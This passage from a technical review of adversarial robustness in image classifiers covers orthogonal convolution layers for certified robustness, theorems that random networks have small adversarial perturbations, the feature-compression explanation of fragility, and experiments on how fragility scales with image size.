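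Mixing, shifting and unmixing the channels is a convolution, although Hu and colleagues call the design "convolution-free". R divides the channel space into five perpendicular parts, one for each of the four directions of movement and one that stays in place. Let P0 to P4 be the projectors onto these parts. The output at a pixel is P0 times the input there, plus each of the other projectors times the input at one of the four neighbouring pixels. The kernel is therefore shaped like a plus sign, with the projectors as its weights. Its symbol multiplies each part by a number of magnitude 1, so the layer is BCOP's building block with five parts instead of two. Unlike BCOP, LipNeXt does not assemble larger kernels within a layer, and relies on the depth of the network instead.

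A theorem that Li and colleagues credit to Kautsky and Turcajová suggests that little is lost. In one dimension, every orthogonal convolution is a chain of such steps, so it can learn only which combinations of channels to move. In two dimensions, the chains cover only some orthogonal convolutions, and whether a simple extension would cover the rest was still open when Li and colleagues wrote.

Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141 from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4 per cent, perhaps because the network then lost information about position. Zero padding did slightly better than circular padding without the learned position numbers (72.4 against 72.1 per cent), since the zeros mark the edges, but slightly worse with them (72.6 against 73.2 per cent).

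Since only square matrices remain to be learned, LipNeXt can keep them orthogonal by multiplying each one by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A at every training step. For the smallest steps, it replaces the exponential with I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so each step can lengthen a vector slightly, by less than one part in a million when the entries of A have a combined norm below 0.05. These errors add up, so the program resets all the singular values to 1 after each pass through the training images. A version with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the block reflector network with 86 million weights.

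### What the guarantee costs

The most visible drawback is lower accuracy on unchanged images. BCOP reaches 72.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95 per cent for the ordinary networks in earlier sections. Accuracy falls further when networks are trained for a larger guaranteed radius. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt trained for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on unchanged images than the one trained for 0.141. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, those with almost-orthogonal layers have the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.424 but the lowest accuracy on unchanged images.

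Much of the recent improvement depends on extra data. Without it, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised certified accuracy at radius 0.141 by 2 points but lowered it at radius 0.424 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network's accuracy to 79.2 per cent at the smaller radius and 54.9 per cent at the larger. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

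Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself rule out any classifier, since scaling down an ordinary network's scores does not change the labels it predicts. It is harder to say whether a particular design can represent every function with a constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that some designs, including residual networks with ReLU, can approximate all such functions with a single output, but the question is still open for functions with several outputs. A classifier has one output per label, so the proofs do not yet cover the networks in the tables.

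Constrained networks also have practical drawbacks. Li and colleagues left out batch normalisation, which can enlarge changes, and residual connections, which are hard to combine with preserving lengths. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a constrained network that locates objects in photographs. They could not start from an existing trained network because its weights are not orthogonal. They also left the part that predicts the objects' outlines unconstrained, since nobody knows how well constrained networks can represent such numerical outputs. Still, after adversarial training, the constrained detector scored up to 15 points higher on attacks absent from training than an ordinary detector that had received the same adversarial training.

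## 2020–2026: Random networks that are fooled although no layer amplifies much

A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still be easy to fool if its scores are small. Take an input x with d entries, each 1 or −1, and label it by the sign of w · x, where w is a random vector of length 1, so that the Lipschitz constant is 1. The length of x is √d, but the score w · x approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so its absolute value is below 2 in about 95 per cent of cases, however large d is. Moving x a distance of |w · x| along w towards the decision boundary brings the score to zero, and moving it further in the same direction flips the label.

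For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, √d is 388. A change of length 1 then moves a typical value by 0.0026, a third of a brightness step on a scale from −1 to 1. Random noise of length 1 moves the score by about 1/388, so noise would have to be roughly as long as the photograph to flip the label. Adding linear layers whose singular values all equal one before w makes no difference, because the layers and w together still act as a random vector of length 1. A w pointing along x would give a score of 388. The random classifier is fragile because its w barely aligns with x, which keeps the score small, and not because it amplifies the change.

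### From fully connected to convolutional networks

Several theorems show that deep networks behave much like this linear example before training, when their weights are random. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) considers fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer has fewer units than the one before. It proves that in most of these networks, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, and that following the gradient of the score finds it.

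Later work removed most of the conditions. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) showed that a single gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths do not differ exponentially, and Montanari and Wu (2023) dropped the condition on width. Some limit on depth is necessary, because certain very deep random networks compute nearly constant functions.

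*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives the first such proof for convolutional networks. Applying the same rotation to the input's channel values at every position is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights. If those weights are independent and normal, the rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, so an input to a random network behaves like a randomly rotated copy of that input in a fixed network. The proof does not use the layers' singular values or Lipschitz constants.

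Now suppose that every activation function is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output. Negating the network's input then negates its score. When c is even, this negation is a rotation, so positive and negative scores are equally common among the rotated copies. When c is large, an isoperimetric inequality implies that almost every rotation lies close to any set that contains half of all rotations. Almost every copy is therefore close to one with the opposite label. This holds for any number of later layers, whatever their widths and spectral norms.

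For any τ, the theorem guarantees that an adversarial change exists with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). Its length is at most τ/√(c − 2) times the spectral norm of the input, where c is the number of channels and the input is written as a matrix with one row per channel. With 1,000 channels and τ = 10, the probability is at least 0.91 and the change is at most 32 per cent as long as the input, or about 1 per cent if the input resembles noise at many positions. The theorem gives no useful bound for ordinary photographs, because they have three channels and it requires an even number. With four channels, it allows changes longer than the image itself. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, but neither proof gives a method for finding the change.

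### The singular values of a random convolution

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) returned to singular values and obtained both a shorter distance to an adversarial example and a way to find one. Their layers act on a grid with wrap-around edges. A layer with c input channels and k kernel positions has independent normal weights with variance 1/(kc), which keeps the outputs about as large as the inputs.

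The layer's full matrix repeats the same few weights many times, so theorems about matrices with independent entries do not apply to it. But the layer can be split into one small matrix per frequency, and standard methods can bound the singular values of each. On a grid of N positions, the chance that a given frequency has a singular value outside the range 0.05 to 30 is at most 0.01/N. There are N frequencies, so all the layer's singular values lie in this range with probability at least 0.99.

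To bound how much a small matrix can stretch a vector, Daniely and Mehalel choose a finite set of directions such that every direction is close to one in the set. The size of this set grows exponentially with the number of channels, but the probability that the matrix stretches a given direction too much shrinks faster.

The proof of the lower bound requires 20,000 times as many input channels as output channels, and more than 400 million output channels. No real layer comes close to this. But the main theorem depends only on the upper bound, which holds even if the layer has twice as many output channels as input channels.

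The 30 is also far larger than it needs to be. For large random matrices with this scaling, the singular values typically lie between 1 − √r and 1 + √r, where r is the number of output channels divided by the number of input channels (for r up to 1). When there are as many output channels as input channels, the norm is about 2. Singla and Feizi's measurements agree with this. They found a norm of 48.8 for random 3 by 3 kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels, which becomes 2.03 after rescaling.

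### One gradient step flips the answer

Daniely and Mehalel combine several such layers with a final random vector that produces one score, whose sign is the label. They prove that for any fixed input x with entries between −1 and 1, with probability at least 0.95 over the weights, a single gradient step flips the label and is no longer than a constant that does not depend on the image size. If most entries of x are not close to zero, the step's length is therefore at most of order ‖x‖/√d, where d now counts all the input values, not only the channels.

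The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The score at x is at most a constant a in magnitude.
- The gradient of the score at x has length at least a constant g.
- Within a distance of 2a/g from x, the gradient changes by at most g/3.

Suppose the score is positive and x moves against the gradient by 2a divided by the gradient's length. If the gradient stayed constant, the score would fall by 2a. The gradient can change by up to a third along the way, so the score falls by at least 4a/3. It started at a or less, so it ends at −a/3 or less.

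The bound on the score works as in the linear example. For the gradient, the proof shows that as a random vector passes through the layers, each layer keeps at least a fixed share of the vector's squared length. This requires an activation function whose slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero.

The upper bound on the singular values keeps the gradient nearly constant near x, so a large random network is almost linear there. Because no layer stretches a change more than 30-fold, a step of constant length changes the slopes of the activation functions by a bounded total amount, however large the image is. The backpropagated gradient is spread over all positions, so each of its entries is only about 1/√N in size, apart from a logarithmic factor. The changes in slope multiply these small entries, so their combined effect shrinks as the image grows.

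A bound on the layer norms usually guarantees robustness, but here it helps to prove vulnerability. If the layers could strongly amplify a change in the input, the slopes might change so much during the step that the gradient at x would no longer predict the score. Lowering the norms does not necessarily make a network easier to fool, because scaling down the final weights shrinks the score and the gradient by the same factor.

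### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes how the distance scales with image size, not how far an attacker must move an ordinary photograph. For one convolutional layer with softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), shifted to pass through zero, the constants in the proof allow a step as long as about 29,500. An input whose entries are all 1 or −1 is longer than that only if it has more than 870 million entries. The limit is this large because the proof also covers very unlucky draws of the random weights. A far shorter step is enough to fool a typical random network.

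Each additional layer multiplies the guaranteed length by about six, so the result is meaningful only for a fixed number of layers. The number of channels must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. For five layers on a 56 by 56 grid, the constants require about 3,000 channels in every layer, while a colour photograph has three. The number of channels also cannot increase too much from one layer to the next.

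The proof does not cover ReLU because ReLU's slope jumps at zero, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would. Zero padding seems to be a smaller obstacle, since the upper bound on the layer norms still holds. The gradient argument assumes that every input value feeds the same number of outputs, and zero padding breaks this assumption only near the edges.

The most serious restriction of these theorems is that they assume random weights. Training can enlarge the scores relative to the gradient, and none of the theorems shows how much of the original fragility remains afterward.

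### The feature-compression account

A different explanation is that classifiers use little of their input. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) considers a classifier that first reduces N input values to M numbers, using a random linear map. To make an input x look like another input t to this classifier, an attacker only has to add the part of t − x that the map detects, which is about √(M/N) times as long as t − x. If the map reduces 10,000 values to 100, that part is about a tenth as long as t − x.

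Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, developed this idea by comparing networks with the best possible classifier. Their simplest theorem concerns d inputs, each with d random normal entries and its own label. With high probability, any two inputs are at least about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest known input therefore tolerates any change shorter than half that distance, which is about 70 when d = 10,000.

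If a linear network gives each label a score of 1 for its own input and 0 for all the others, the weights for a label must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 inputs, which leaves one possible direction. The component of the label's own input along this direction is a standard normal number, so its size is about 1, while the whole input has length √d. Removing this component reduces the score from 1 to 0. Gao and colleagues prove that a change of constant length is enough to switch the label, so the network has only about 1/√d of the best possible robustness. They prove a similar result for 2^d inputs in two classes.

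They attribute the vulnerability more to the angle of the gradient than to its size. In a linear network, however, the two describe the same thing. The difference between the scores of two inputs is the length of the gradient times the distance between the inputs times the cosine of the angle θ between the gradient and the line joining them. For a given score difference and distance, a small cosine therefore means a long gradient. This explanation is compatible with attributing the vulnerability to amplification by the whole network, relative to its score gaps, but not to large layer norms alone.

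This kind of compression differs from the concentration of weights in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, and it can occur even if every layer's singular values all equal one.

### Tests of the compression account

Gao and colleagues first trained small linear networks on data like those in the theorem, with d = 12 and 4,096 inputs. Of 50 networks, 20 classified all the training inputs correctly, and 18 of these had learned nearly the weights that the theorem assumes. For these 18, the theorem predicted that the networks would tolerate, on average, 0.33 of the change that the optimal classifier tolerates, and the measured angle gave 0.36. This supports the calculation but is weak evidence about networks that learn other weights. In one earlier run whose weights did not fit the assumption, the prediction was 0.07 and the measurement was 0.78.

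For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues added up the gradient's changing effect along the straight line from one image to an image of another class. On MNIST, they erased part of a handwritten 7 until the network classified it as a 1. On ImageNet, they paired photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds. The table gives the length of the adversarial change as a fraction of half the distance between the two images.

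| Images | Predicted share | Share in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five pairs | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| ImageNet, four pairs | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The MNIST predictions were close for four of the five pairs, but the network was much less fragile than the theorem's worst case. With 784 pixels, 1/√d is 0.036, about a seventh of the smallest share in the attacks. The attack may also have missed shorter changes.

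The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. All four attacks had almost the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that their size was fixed rather than minimized. Half the distance between two photographs is also an upper limit on what a classifier can tolerate at both of them. In the theorem, the nearest-input classifier reaches that limit because the known inputs are the only ones. But other photographs of dogs may lie much closer, and nobody knows how robust an optimal classifier of photographs would be. In 2026 the group published a short version under the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

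### What happens as images get larger

The random-network theorems and the compression account can both be tested on trained networks by increasing the image dimension d. If they apply, the length of the change needed to fool a network should stay about constant, while the length of the images grows in proportion to √d.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image datasets, each at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. They shrank the same large pictures to each size to keep the content the same. For each network they measured the mean squared change per input value enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Among the most robust networks for each dataset and size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest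 and largest images. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of inputs grows.

If the change had constant length, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39, because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The published figures are easier to compare when converted into Euclidean lengths. The first three columns of results are for photographs of food in 30 classes, and the last is for identifying which of ten image generators made a picture.

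| Image side | MobileNet, food | ResNet-50, food | ResNet-50, food, adversarial training | ResNet-50, generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 2.71 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 4.12 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 5.22 | 0.16 |

The ordinary MobileNet comes close to the prediction. For both ResNet-50s trained on food, the length more than doubled, but it would have had to grow 6.25-fold to keep pace with the images. On the generator task, ResNet-50's length even fell, which is worse than the theories predict. A constant length is a reasonable first guess for some trained networks, but the task and the training method matter a great deal. All of these networks used components already trained on other images, so none started from random weights.

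Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether each class is spread out over the space of possible images, an assumption of older theorems stating that high dimension makes every classifier vulnerable. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical side of this box shrank from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. The figures are rough because the team had to use rotations, crops and similar edits to enlarge each class to at least 30,000 images. But with classes this concentrated, the theorem they examined gives a probability below zero, so it predicts nothing. They leave open whether the cause of the vulnerability lies in geometry, the data or the networks.

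The extra pixels cannot be the whole cause. A network for 256 by 256 images could average each 4 by 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained on 64 by 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined network would tolerate at least as large a mean squared change as the small one. Averaging would also remove fine detail, which would reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on it.
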